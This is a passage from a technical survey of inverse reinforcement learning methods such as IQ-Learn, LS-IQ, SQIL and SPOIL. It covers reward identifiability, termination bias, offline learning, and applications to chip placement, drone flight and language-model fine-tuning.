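The size of the reward therefore depends on the entropy weight. With a weight of 0.01, which Garg and colleagues used for the MuJoCo tasks, the learner in the two-state example leaves s1 79.9% of the time, and the reward is 0.0004 for pressing A and −0.016 for pressing B.

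To see which reward the method tends towards, write the reward as r = λu, where λ is the entropy weight. The objective then becomes

λ E_E[log π_u(a|s)] − λ² E_E[u²]/4

where π_u is the soft-optimal policy for u with an entropy weight of 1. When λ is small, the first term dominates, so u has to explain the expert's actions almost perfectly. Many rewards do, and the second term picks the one with the smallest average square on the expert's data. In the example, this is about 0.04 for A and −1.58 for B, and its average square is 0.06. Every state-only reward that explains the expert has an average square of at least 0.33, even with the most favourable constant added.

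Here the penalty favours a reward that depends on which button is pressed over one that would still work after the rewiring. Punishing B adds little to the penalty because the expert rarely presses it. A state-only reward is penalised at every step for the difference between s1 and s2, and the expert spends most of the discounted time in s2. After the rewiring, an agent with the reward IQ-Learn selects would leave s1 only 7% of the time.

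### What the 0.99 correlation measures

The main evidence that IQ-Learn recovers real rewards comes from Hopper, where Garg and colleagues trained it on ten demonstrations and compared the total recovered reward in each episode with the true total. The Pearson correlation was 0.99, where 1 would mean that one total rises exactly linearly with the other. GAIL scored 0.90 and SQIL 0.72 on the same test. IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on Half-Cheetah and 0.67 on Pong.

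A high correlation with episode totals is easy to get on some of these tasks. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step on which a pole stays upright, so the true total is the length of the episode. A reward with the same positive value at every step would correlate perfectly with that total without containing any information about how to balance the pole. Hopper also gives a fixed bonus for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen, so long episodes have high totals there too. Pong gives a reward only when a player wins a point, and it had the lowest correlation.

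Comparing totals also misses the differences that matter for transfer. The table gives the discounted totals of three episodes from the two-state example, where the agent stays in s2 once it arrives.

| Buttons pressed in s1 | Total under the button reward | Total under the state-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.386 | 15.871 |
| B, A | −0.201 | 14.284 |
| B, B, A | −1.629 | 12.856 |

The totals differ by 14.485 in every row, so their correlation is exactly 1. But after the rewiring, the agent goes to s2 under one reward and stays in s1 under the other. A high correlation between episode totals is good evidence that a reward ranks behaviour correctly in the environment it came from, but not that it would work in another.

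Garg and colleagues compared IQ-Learn with classic maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a small grid, and found very similar rewards in less than a third of the time. This supports the claim that IQ-Learn solves the same problem faster, but it doesn't show whether either reward is the true one, because both methods leave the reward ambiguous in the same way.

The robustness tests of IQ-Learn changed where episodes start and what the goal is, but not the dynamics. In LunarLander, the start moved from the top centre of the screen to the top left. With ten demonstrations from the original task, IQ-Learn learned to fly back to the centre and land, with an average return of 250. In a task where a robot arm has to reach a target that moves between episodes, it scored 926 from 50 demonstrations, against about 990 for the expert, 440 for GAIL and 325 for behavioural cloning. In both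 tests, IQ-Learn trained on the demonstrations in the new conditions, so the results are evidence about imitation, not about reusing a reward learned earlier.

### A reward for chip layouts

*How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (Chen, Xue et al., 2026) tests reuse more directly, on the placement of macros, the large blocks such as memory that chip designers position before the smaller components. Earlier reinforcement-learning methods mostly rewarded short wires and often fell short of human layouts. Chen and colleagues took 50 expert-level layouts of a single chip design and turned each into a demonstration by assuming an order in which the expert had placed the macros. They trained IQ-Learn on these demonstrations, extracted the reward Q(s,a) − γV(s'), and trained separate policies on it.

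They scored each reward by how often it rated the expert's position above a set of randomly chosen legal positions, using one training design in each of two benchmarks. The preference-trained reward in the table comes from their other method, which learns to rate the expert's position above a random one.

| Design | IQ-Learn reward | Preference-trained reward | Wire-length reward | Random reward |
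|---|---|---|---|---|
| ariane133 (training) | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| superblue1 (training) | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| ariane136 (new) | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| superblue18 (new) | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

On superblue18, which differs a lot from its training design, the IQ-Learn reward was correct about half as often as on superblue1, and the preference-trained reward did no better than a random one. Chen and colleagues then reused the rewards, without retraining them, on seven new designs from the superblue benchmark. Policies trained on the IQ-Learn reward had the best average rank among five methods on five of six measures, including wire length and congestion, but not on the worst timing violation.

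This is encouraging evidence that the reward generalises to new chips, but the dynamics don't change between chips, since placing a block at a position puts it there on every design. The test therefore concerns new states, and the result depends on how well the Q-network generalises to them. The placement steps are also deterministic, so the extracted reward equals log π_Q(a|s) plus the shaping term V(s) − γV(s'), where π_Q is IQ-Learn's own policy. A new policy trained on this reward learns to choose positions to which π_Q already assigns high probability. The comparison doesn't include π_Q, so it is unclear how much the separate reward and the second round of training added.

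### Demonstrators who are not soft-optimal

All the identification results assume that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, which implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Real mistakes often don't follow this pattern. Suppose drivers fail to brake for a cyclist once in 1,000 encounters because they didn't see the cyclist. The inferred difference in Q between braking and not braking is then log 999 ≈ 6.9. The inferred difference would be the same if the drivers chose the worse of two parking spaces once in 1,000 times.

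Some wrong assumptions are harmless. If the true entropy weight is 2 and the learner assumes 1, the recovered reward is half as large as it should be, but the best behaviour is the same. A wrong discount factor can change the best behaviour. Suppose an expert stays in s1 80% of the time with the original buttons, and the learner assumes that reward depends only on the state. With γ = 0.9, the learner infers that the reward per step is 0.07 higher in s2 than in s1. With γ = 0.8, it infers that the reward is 0.12 lower in s2. An agent that maximised the inferred reward without an entropy bonus would go to s2 in the first case and stay in s1 forever in the second.

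A demonstrator can also be mistaken about the environment. Suppose the expert wants to reach s2, with the reward of 1.763 per step from before, but wrongly believes that button B leads there. The expert presses B 80% of the time and mostly stays in s1. A learner that knows the true dynamics and assumes γ = 0.9 again infers a difference of 0.07, so the inferred reward captures almost none of the expert's preference for s2. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that the standard models of behaviour are not robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

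We can't detect this from the recordings, because the inferred reward reproduces the confused expert's behaviour exactly and more data would only make the estimate more precise. The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour still hold when no reward in the chosen class fits the expert, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting reward in the class, which needn't be close to what the expert wanted.

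Watching the demonstrator in several environments helps to identify the reward only if the model of the demonstrator is right. An agent that maximises a reward r and an agent that minimises −r behave identically in every environment, so changing the environment can't distinguish them. *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because absurd explanations, such as that the demonstrator is minimising −r, are about as simple as the correct one. Identifying the reward also requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply it.

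## Instability during training and the least-squares repair

The quality of a recovered reward depends on the Q-function behind it, and IQ-Learn's Q-function can become unstable when the learner trains by acting in the environment. The reward for unfamiliar actions can fall without limit, the end of an episode gets an arbitrary value, and random transitions distort the reward penalty. *LS-IQ* (Least Squares Inverse Q-Learning), a 2023 paper by Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, mainly addresses the first two problems.

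### Rewards without a lower limit

In IQ-Learn's theory, the χ² penalty covers only the expert's data, and the best reward is (1 − ρ_π/ρ_E)/(2c), where ρ_π and ρ_E are how often the learner and the expert visit a state-action pair and c is the strength of the penalty. This reward can't rise above 1/(2c), but it has no lower limit. A new learner spends most of its time in states the expert never visited, where ρ_E is zero and nothing in the objective stops the reward from falling. Q-values add up rewards over many steps, so they can fall much further.

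Garg and colleagues also penalised the learner's rewards in their online experiments, but their analysis covers only the expert version. Al-Hafez and colleagues worked out what the practical version optimises. With half the penalty on each kind of data, and leaving out the entropy bonus, the objective is

E_E[r] − E_π[r] − (c/2) E_E[r²] − (c/2) E_π[r²]

Setting the derivative for each state-action pair to zero gives the best reward:

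r = (1/c) (ρ_E − ρ_π)/(ρ_E + ρ_π)

The optimal reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. Substituting it back into the objective gives χ²(ρ_E‖ρ_mix)/c, where ρ_mix is the average of the expert's and the learner's occupancy measures. This χ² never exceeds 1, because ρ_mix is at least half of ρ_E at every state-action pair.

In the lorry example, suppose the learner tosses a coin to choose between staying back and overtaking, and c = ½. The table gives the best reward for each action.

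| Expert overtakes | Penalty on expert data only | Penalty on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the time | 0.38 / −1.5 | 0.46 / −0.86 |
| 1% of the time | 0.49 / −49 | 0.66 / −1.92 |
| Never | 0.5 / no lower limit | 0.67 / −2 |

Because the mixture penalty depends on the learner's own behaviour, exp(Q − V) is no longer exactly the policy that solves the inner problem. The exact policy maximises the total of r + (c/2)r² plus entropy. To account for the extra term, Al-Hafez and colleagues train a "regularization critic", which estimates future squared rewards. The critic had little effect in their experiments, possibly because r + (c/2)r² increases with r for r between −1/c and 1/c, so the extra term never reverses the order of two single-step rewards.

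### Reinforcement learning with two fixed rewards

The mixture objective has a simpler form. Completing the square for the expert's terms and for the learner's terms gives

r − (c/2)r² = 1/(2c) − (c/2)(r − 1/c)²

−r − (c/2)r² = 1/(2c) − (c/2)(r + 1/c)²

The constants don't affect the solution. For a fixed policy, maximising the objective over rewards is therefore the same as minimising E_E[(r − 1/c)²] + E_π[(r + 1/c)²]. With the implicit reward in place of r, this becomes

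E_E[ (Q(s,a) − (1/c + γ E[V(s')]))² ] + E_π[ (Q(s,a) − (−1/c + γ E[V(s')]))² ]

Each squared term is the square of a Bellman error, which is the difference between Q and the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation for a given reward. So the learner is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/c for every expert step and −1/c for every step of its own. If the expert and the learner take the same action in the same state, the two targets pull Q in opposite directions, and the least-squares compromise between them gives the best reward derived above.

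The penalty weight c therefore sets the scale of the Q-function. With c = ½ the targets are 2 and −2, and with γ = 0.99 all Q-values should lie between −200 and 200.

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had derived nearly the same algorithm differently. SQIL runs soft Q-learning on batches that are half demonstrations, with fixed rewards of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for the learner's. Reddy and colleagues started from behavioural cloning with a penalty on the squared implicit reward. They showed that the gradient of this penalised objective is proportional to the gradient of SQIL's loss plus the value of the start state. As in IQ-Learn, the penalty passes value back to states that lead to the expert's, which gives the learner an incentive to return after straying.

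SQIL beat behavioural cloning and was competitive with GAIL on image-based games and simulated control tasks. Its reward signal weakens as the learner improves, because the replay buffer fills with expert-like steps that earn 0. With equal numbers of demonstration and learner steps in each batch, the effective reward for copying the expert stays at ½ or more. Reddy and colleagues found that performance didn't suffer if they stopped training once the loss converged.

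No mixture penalty gives exactly SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0. But 1 and 0 are ½ plus or minus ½, so SQIL's rewards are those of the mixture objective with c = 2, plus a bonus of ½ at every step. If episodes never end, the bonus adds the same constant to every Q-value and doesn't change the policy. If episodes can end and the value after the end is zero, the bonus encourages the learner to prolong them.

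### What the end of an episode is worth

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* identified this kind of bias in adversarial methods. GAIL's usual reward is never negative, so longer episodes can earn more. Suppose an agent starts in room X, can move between X and Y, and can end the episode by leaving from Y. The expert goes straight from X to Y and out, while a learner goes back to X once before leaving. If visit counts are not discounted, the best discriminator gives rewards of log 2 ≈ 0.69 for moving from X to Y, log 3 ≈ 1.10 for leaving and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the detour earns 2.44 and the expert's route 1.78, so the reward favors the detour.

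Rewards that are mostly negative, such as AIRL's early in training, have the opposite effect. Both biases come from giving the absorbing state a value of zero, which is higher than the value of continuing when every reward is negative and lower when every reward is positive.

IQ-Learn makes the same assumption, since its code drops γV(s') from the implicit reward when s' ends the episode. With targets of 2 and −2, the value for a simulated robot that is still learning to walk falls towards −200 if it keeps staggering through states the expert never visited. Falling over ends the episode with a last target of only −2, so it gets a much higher value than staggering on.

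With fixed rewards, the absorbing state can be assigned a consistent value. If it gives the same reward r_A at every later step, that value is r_A/(1 − γ). Al-Hafez and colleagues set r_A to 1/c after expert transitions and −1/c after the learner's, so the values here are 200 and −200. The target for the robot's fall becomes −2 − 0.99 × 200 = −200, the same value as never returning to the expert's path. Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that the corresponding Bellman update still converges to the right Q-function if the absorbing state's value is correct.

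The new treatment of absorbing states was tested on a toy task in which a point starts in one of four squares and has to reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never enters one. The agent solved the task with the new treatment but didn't reach the goal consistently with IQ-Learn's.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* had tried a similar formula and found it much less stable than letting the network learn the value of the absorbing state step by step. This was probably because its absorbing reward came from a discriminator that kept changing during training, and with γ = 0.99 the formula multiplies every change by about 100. In LS-IQ the absorbing reward is constant.

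### Keeping the Q-function in range

A Q-network learns partly from its own estimates, which is called bootstrapping, because the target for Q(s,a) contains V(s'). An overestimate of V(s') raises the target, which can raise later estimates, and the values can grow far beyond what the rewards could produce. Fixed rewards put known limits on the values, so Al-Hafez and colleagues clip the target network's output to the range from −1/(c(1 − γ)) to 1/(c(1 − γ)). They report that IQ-Learn's targets often fell outside this range.

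Clipping requires a Q-function without entropy bonuses, because the bonuses have no fixed limit when actions are continuous. LS-IQ therefore moves them into a separate "entropy critic" and adds its output back when it updates the policy. In practice, one network can serve as both this critic and the regularization critic.

Training the policy on a small set of expert states also made it very sure of its actions there, even if it never visited those states itself, and this shrank the entropy bonus for the expert's steps. Al-Hafez and colleagues prevent this by limiting how far the bonus on expert states can drift from its values on the learner's own states.

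The last change in LS-IQ replaces the bootstrapped target on expert data with a constant. If every expert step earns a reward of 1/c forever, the expert's Q-value is 1/(c(1 − γ)), or 200 in the example, and LS-IQ trains Q(s,a) directly towards that value for every expert transition. The argument is that bootstrapping fixes only the differences between successive values. In a cyclic task such as walking, where recordings stop at a time limit instead of reaching an absorbing state, the expert data don't determine the overall level of Q.

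Al-Hafez and colleagues say that this change is "only justified intuitively" and that the new objective isn't strictly equivalent to the old one. The ideal of 200 also conflicts with the theory in the previous steps, where the best reward is zero once the learner matches the expert. The change also makes the recovered reward less informative. If Q and V are close to 200 along the whole expert path, the implicit reward is about 2 at every step, whatever the expert was doing.

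### Tests on simulated robots

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with IQ-Learn, SQIL, GAIL and a GAIL variant called VAIL on five standard MuJoCo tasks and on Atlas, a new task in which a simulated humanoid robot with ten motorised joints must match an expert's walking speed. They reimplemented all the methods in one software library and checked that the results were comparable to the originals.

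The original IQ-Learn code uses one of two variants, depending on the task. One directly estimates the average reward of the learner's transitions. The other uses the telescoping identity and treats every state the learner visits as a start state. The direct variant did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, but not on Ant and Half-Cheetah, where episodes almost always run to the time limit. Al-Hafez and colleagues suspect that the direct variant penalises falls too little, and that the telescoping variant suffers less because it holds down the value of all visited states.

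That explanation fits the pattern, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The test of absorbing states covered only Humanoid, on the grounds that Walker and Hopper are too easy to show the effect. Yet Walker and Hopper are two of the tasks where the direct variant failed.

The Humanoid test used targets of 2 and −2, no constant target on expert data and no extra critics:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
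| Clipping and closed-form absorbing values | Learned the task. Q-values of falls settled at −200 |
| Clipping only | Some runs failed. Q-values of falls averaged between −2 and −6 |
| Neither | Q-values exploded. Some runs did reasonably well, but results varied widely |

With clipping only, the runs that failed were those in which ordinary steps had Q-values close to or below those of falls. This is direct evidence of termination bias, because a learner with such Q-values gains nothing by staying upright. The version with neither repair is the same as SQIL with symmetric rewards.

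In other ablations, the constant expert target gave one of the largest gains, although it had the weakest theoretical support of the changes. Al-Hafez and colleagues left explaining why it works to future research. Limiting the entropy bonus mattered most on Humanoid, which needs a large entropy weight.

LS-IQ matched or beat the other methods overall with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations. Its penalty and entropy weights were tuned for each task, while the baselines mostly ran with their original authors' settings, so part of its advantage may come from tuning.

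They also removed the expert's actions from the data. LS-IQ then trains a model on the learner's own transitions to predict which action leads from one state to the next, and uses it to fill in the missing actions. Its returns stayed close to those it got with the expert's actions. With IQ-Learn's state-only objective, the direct variant didn't converge on any of the tasks.

### A drone planner built on LS-IQ

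Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) used LS-IQ in *RAPID* to train a drone to fly fast among obstacles. The policy takes a small depth image, the drone's velocity and orientation, and the direction of the goal, and outputs ten waypoints for the next second of flight. The demonstrations were about 100,000 short trajectories from a planner with a full map of each simulated environment. Episodes ended when the drone hit something or reached the goal.

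Kim and colleagues found that learning the absorbing values by bootstrapping often caused instability in this setting, and that computing them in closed form helped. They also changed the absorbing reward after expert transitions from 2 to 0, because values were high at the end of an episode even when the drone was dangerously close to an obstacle. They kept the absorbing reward at −2 for the drone's own episodes.

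They tested four methods in simulated forests, with the goal 60 m ahead and 30 flights per forest. AGILE is an earlier planner that queries an expert during training. The table gives the average distance flown in metres.

| Method | 1 tree per 80 m² | 1 per 50 m² | 1 per 30 m² | 1 per 25 m² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 37.7 | 34.4 | 30.3 | 21.7 |
| LS-IQ with bootstrapped absorbing values | 40.4 | 30.4 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
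| AGILE | 65.8 | 43.0 | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| RAPID | 64.1 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 40.2 |

RAPID and the LS-IQ baseline had the same networks and settings, and differed only in how they treated absorbing states. RAPID's treatment roughly doubled the distance in the three denser forests. But the method that Al-Hafez and colleagues published already used the closed form, which the baseline lacked, so the comparison is better evidence for their repair than against it. RAPID also gave expert endings a lower reward, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the closed form.

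The trained policy also worked on a real drone without further training. It flew through a forest with trees about 2 m apart at up to 8.8 m/s without a collision. It sometimes slowed down sharply before an obstacle, although the expert data had a constant speed of 7 m/s. Kim and colleagues think this shows that the method captured the expert's intention to avoid collisions. The slowing may also come from the large penalty that the designers chose for the endings of the drone's own flights.

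One limitation they list is that their demonstrations are fragments of flights rather than complete episodes. This matters for the absorbing-state repair because the learner's own endings all get the same low value, whether the drone reached the goal or hit a tree. The learner can therefore learn that the goal is better only from expert endings.

### One next state for each step

None of the repairs above was designed for random transitions, so the sampling bias in IQ-Learn's squared penalty also affects the squared Bellman errors here. Let y be the fixed reward target and X = Q(s,a) − y − γV(s') the error computed from one sampled next state. Then

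E[X²] = (E[X])² + Var[X]

= (E[X])² + γ² Var[V(s')]

because Q(s,a) and y are the same for every next state. The first term is the squared Bellman error the learner wants to minimise. The second is a bias, and Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, points out that more data doesn't remove it.

Suppose one action leads to a state worth 5, and another leads to states worth 0 or 10 with equal chances. With γ = 0.99, the second action adds 0.98 × 25 = 24.5 to the loss even if its Q-value is correct. The learner can reduce this only by giving the two next states more similar values, which is harmful if one of them is a crash. Large absorbing values make the effect stronger. If a step leads to a fall worth −200 one time in ten and otherwise to a state worth 0, the extra term is about 3,500.

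A target network avoids much of the problem. It computes V(s') from a frozen copy of the Q-network, so the variance doesn't depend on the weights being trained and drops out of the gradient. But the update then no longer follows the gradient of IQ-Learn's objective, so the concavity result doesn't apply to it. LS-IQ's constant target on expert data removes V(s') from the expert's half of the loss. The MuJoCo tasks have deterministic dynamics, so Al-Hafez and colleagues' results on them are little evidence of how well LS-IQ works with random transitions.

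With two independent next states for the same state and action, the product of the two errors averages to exactly (E[X])². *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) discusses the need for two samples, usually called the double-sampling problem. A simulator that can return to an earlier state can supply the second sample, but a log of human driving can't. For recorded data, Kang corrects the bias with a second function that predicts V(s') from (s,a). The smallest average squared error such a prediction can achieve equals the variance of V(s'), so the learner can subtract the fitted function's error from the loss. The problem then becomes a min-max game again, with gradient steps that alternate between the two functions.

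## Learning from recorded data alone

LS-IQ and the drone planner learned by acting in a simulator. With medical records or logs from real cars, a learner often has only the recordings and can't try out actions of its own. IQ-Learn has an offline form for this case, but it is much closer to behavioural cloning than the online form is.

### Cloning plus a penalty

Offline, Garg and colleagues estimate the start-state term of IQ-Learn's objective by averaging V(s) − γV(s') over the expert's transitions, because using only the recorded start states led to overfitting. Both terms of the objective then come from the same transitions. Without a reward penalty, the next states cancel and what remains is E_E[log π_Q(a|s)], the objective of behavioural cloning. Shuffling the next states among the recordings would change nothing. With the χ² penalty, the learner minimises

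−E_E[log π_Q(a|s)] + (1/4α) E_E[(Q(s,a) − γV(s'))²]

The second term is the squared implied reward. Offline, the objective therefore contains information about the dynamics only in this regulariser, which was originally meant to keep rewards small.

Garg and colleagues point out that this is also the objective of conservative Q-learning with every reward set to zero. Conservative Q-learning is a method for offline reinforcement learning, where the recordings include rewards. It fits Q to those rewards with a squared Bellman error, and adds the term V(s) − Q(s,a) to avoid overestimating the value of actions that the recordings don't contain. IQ-Learn has no rewards to fit, so it learns to imitate through this added term, and the Bellman error serves only as a regularizer.

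### What the next states add

In the example of three equally good routes to the station, the first fork separates one route from the other two. Suppose the recordings cover all three, and ignore discounting. The penalty is zero only if every recorded step has an implied reward of zero. The Q-values then come only from the entropy bonuses, so, as before, two thirds of the traffic takes the branch with two routes. The penalty pulls the policy towards using all three routes equally, while an entropy bonus at each step would pull every fork towards an even split. The penalty therefore uses the dynamics, because its effect depends on where each road leads.

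Suppose the recordings contain a single route that never passes the same place twice. If Q is a table, the penalty doesn't constrain the policy. The learner can work backwards from the end, setting Q for each recorded step to the value of the next state, and choose any Q-values for the other roads. Every policy can therefore reach zero penalty, so the best solution is a perfect clone. With such data, the penalty can only help by changing how a neural network generalises between similar states.

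Garg and colleagues tested whether the next states help by training offline IQ-Learn on one CartPole trajectory with γ = 0.99 and again with γ = 0, which reduces the penalty to Q(s,a)². Training converged with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0 it was unstable and the policy's returns fell sharply as training continued. This is the most direct evidence that the next states matter offline, but it comes from one easy task.

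The penalty gives the learner no information about states missing from the data. In the 100-step task, for example, the expert never entered the bad state, so the offline loss doesn't include that state. Garg and colleagues tested only the online version on this task. On LunarLander with a shifted start, the online version did well, but the offline learner typically flew off the screen.

### Tests on simple control tasks

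The main offline benchmark used CartPole, Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) and LunarLander. Garg and colleagues kept every 20th step of the expert's trajectories on the first two tasks and every 5th step on LunarLander, so a 500-step CartPole episode leaves 25 recorded steps. They trained on 1 to 15 trajectories with ten random seeds and scored each policy over 300 episodes. IQ-Learn matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole from a single trajectory. It clearly beat cloning, ValueDICE and two methods designed for offline use, and SQIL wasn't competitive.

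*Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) argues that behavioral cloning wastes information about which states the expert visits, so its method also trains a model of those states. *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, by Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024), uses the next states more explicitly. Its method estimates the transition probabilities from the expert's data and looks for a policy consistent with them. The paper reports better results than many earlier methods on classic control and MuJoCo tasks.

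Offline IQ-Learn falls well short of the online version when the data cover only part of the task. In the reaching task, where the target moves between episodes, Garg and colleagues report these average scores, against about 990 for the expert:

| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn offline | IQ-Learn online |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |

Cloning needed 50 demonstrations to score 325, so offline IQ-Learn got the same result from less than half the data, though both were far from solving the task.

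### SPOIL: keeping the policy as a second player

SPOIL, the algorithm that Moulin and colleagues propose, starts from a standard identity known as the performance-difference lemma. For any reward, the expert's average reward exceeds the learner's by

E_E[Q^π(s,a) − Q^π(s,π)]

where Q^π is the learner's own Q-function under that reward, and Q^π(s,π) is its average over the learner's actions. The true reward is unknown, so the learner can't compute Q^π. If Q^π belongs to a known class of functions, though, the shortfall can't exceed the largest value of

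L(π, Q) = E_E[Q(s,a) − Q(s,π)]

over that class. A policy that keeps this maximum small is therefore close to the expert under every reward the class allows.

Without the entropy bonus, V^π(s) is Q(s,π), so removing the penalty as well turns IQ-Learn's offline objective into L. The next states cancel as before, and SPOIL never uses them. Its information about the environment comes from the choice of function class for Q. If Q can be any function between −1 and 1, the maximum of L is the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states. Minimising this maximum is cloning with a different loss. With a smaller class, the objective leaves out differences in behaviour that couldn't affect the reward.

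The algorithm alternates between two updates:

```
Start with a policy that chooses all actions equally often

Repeat K times:
    Critic: choose the Q in the class that maximises L on the recordings
    Actor:  multiply π(a|s) by exp(η Q(s,a)) and rescale to sum to 1

Return one of the K policies, chosen at random
```

Suppose the expert behind the lorry stays back 80% of the time, Q must lie between −1 and 1, and the step size η is 0.1. The learner starts at 50%, so the critic sets Q to 1 for staying back and −1 for overtaking. The actor moves to 55%, then 60%, and passes 80% in the seventh round. The critic then reverses the signs of Q, and the policy alternates between about 77% and 80%. A smaller step size would narrow this range.

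IQ-Learn instead solves for the policy first and optimises the remaining function of Q, called the dual function. Without an entropy bonus, the best policy against the critic's first Q always stays back. The critic then reverses the signs of Q, and the best policy always overtakes. Without the bonus, the dual function is E_E[Q(s,a) − max Q(s,·)], which is never positive and reaches its maximum of zero when all Q-values are equal. Maximising it can therefore produce a Q-function with no information about the expert. The entropy bonus removes this problem by turning the dual function into the cloning objective, but IQ-Learn then depends on this regularisation.

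This dependence, along with the lack of a performance guarantee, is why Moulin and colleagues keep the policy as a second player.

### What SPOIL's guarantees require

The guarantees require the function class to contain the Q-function of every policy, not just the expert's. They hold for any expert, including one who is inconsistent or influenced by things the recordings don't show. The usual theory of cloning instead assumes that the expert's policy belongs to a known class.

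For general classes of Q-functions, Moulin and colleagues prove a bound on the number of recorded steps that grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error, compared with 1/ε² when Q is linear in known features. Halving the error multiplies the bound by about 16 instead of 4. The bounds differ because the policy after K rounds depends on the sum of K Q-functions. A sum of linear functions is still linear, but a sum of neural networks isn't a network of the same size.

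Both bounds grow quickly with the length of the task. If ε measures the error in total reward, the linear bound contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99. The matching bound for cloning grows with the square of the episode length, which is 10,000 for 100 steps, and with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies. These are worst-case bounds, so they don't predict which method will do better on a given task.

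The first experiment used a random environment with 500 states, 1,000 actions and 7 features. One expert was a soft-optimal policy with 7 parameters, and the other was a three-layer neural network trained to copy the first. SPOIL did well with both. Cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert.

That result fits the theory, but the comparison puts cloning at a disadvantage. Moulin and colleagues optimised the cloned policy until it gave the recorded actions probabilities of almost 1. For an expert that acts randomly, this means memorising the data, so early stopping or a simpler policy class might have closed some of the gap. They also point out that the test environment is much simpler than the policy class, and that cloning should be the better method when the policy class is much simpler than the environment.

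They also construct a problem where existing guarantees for cloning fail. There are five actions, with features −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the expert picks an action with feature x with probability proportional to exp(x²), so it takes the two extremes 94% of the time. A softmax policy that is linear in the feature can't copy this, because its probabilities can only rise, fall or stay level as x increases. But if the reward is also linear in the feature, the uniform policy earns the same reward as the expert, because it has the same average feature. Maximum likelihood also matches the average feature, so cloning with the linear class would choose the uniform policy and match the expert's reward, even though the guarantees fail.

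The neural-network version of SPOIL roughly matched IQ-Learn and beat cloning on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. It replaced the critic's full maximisation with one gradient step, although Moulin and colleagues say their guarantees depend on the full maximisation and probably wouldn't hold after this change. They also report the best policy each method found during training, and identifying that policy requires running the candidates in the environment.

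### Fine-tuning language models

Text generation fits the same framework. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token added. Fine-tuning a language model on example answers is behavioural cloning. The transitions are known and deterministic, so IQ-Learn's squared penalty doesn't have the sampling bias that random transitions cause.

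Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote offline IQ-Learn as cloning with an adjustable extra term:

E_E[ −log π(a|s) + λ (V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s'))² ]

The expression in brackets is the implied reward, and setting λ = 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. The model's output scores (logits) serve as Q-values, so the method needs no second network. Training starts with a short phase of plain cloning.

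The Google DeepMind team tested the method on summarisation, school mathematics and English-to-German translation, using T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small PaLM 2 model. IQ-Learn outperformed cloning by small but fairly consistent margins, most clearly in mathematics. Its outputs for T5 were also more varied. On the PaLM 2 tasks, its advantage was largest at low sampling temperatures, which favour the most probable tokens.

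The translation test shows the effect of λ. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, so higher is better:

| λ | BLEU, development set | BLEU, test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (cloning) | 26.92 | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 29.14 | 34.84 |
| 0.5 | 29.20 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 28.89 | 35.68 |
| 1.0 | 28.92 | 33.69 |

The weakest penalty gave most of the gain, and a penalty 20 times stronger didn't improve results on the development set. Wulfmeier and colleagues report that cloning overfitted on this task, which is consistent with the penalty acting mainly as a regulariser. They also tried cloning with an entropy bonus at each token, which gave worse trade-offs between quality and variety than IQ-Learn. They suggest that IQ-Learn does better because it spreads entropy over whole sequences, as it does over the three routes to the station.

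IQ-Learn needed modestly more computation than cloning. Updating the smallest T5 model timed took 196 milliseconds with IQ-Learn, 189 with cloning and 451 with GAIL. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the times were 1,355, 1,031 and 1,410 milliseconds. GAIL was also hard to stabilise, especially on PaLM 2. Giving the end of the text a learned value, similar to the fix in LS-IQ, did not improve results.

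Also training on the model's own samples made outputs more varied but barely improved task performance. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain this with a toy problem in which the agent sometimes makes a wrong move. Online IQ-Learn's success rate was more than 11% higher than the offline version's when the agent could return to the right path, but statistically indistinguishable from it when the agent couldn't. A language model normally can't delete a token it has written, so it gains less from practice in recovering from mistakes. For this reason, SequenceMatch, an earlier adaptation of IQ-Learn to text, adds a token that deletes the previous one.

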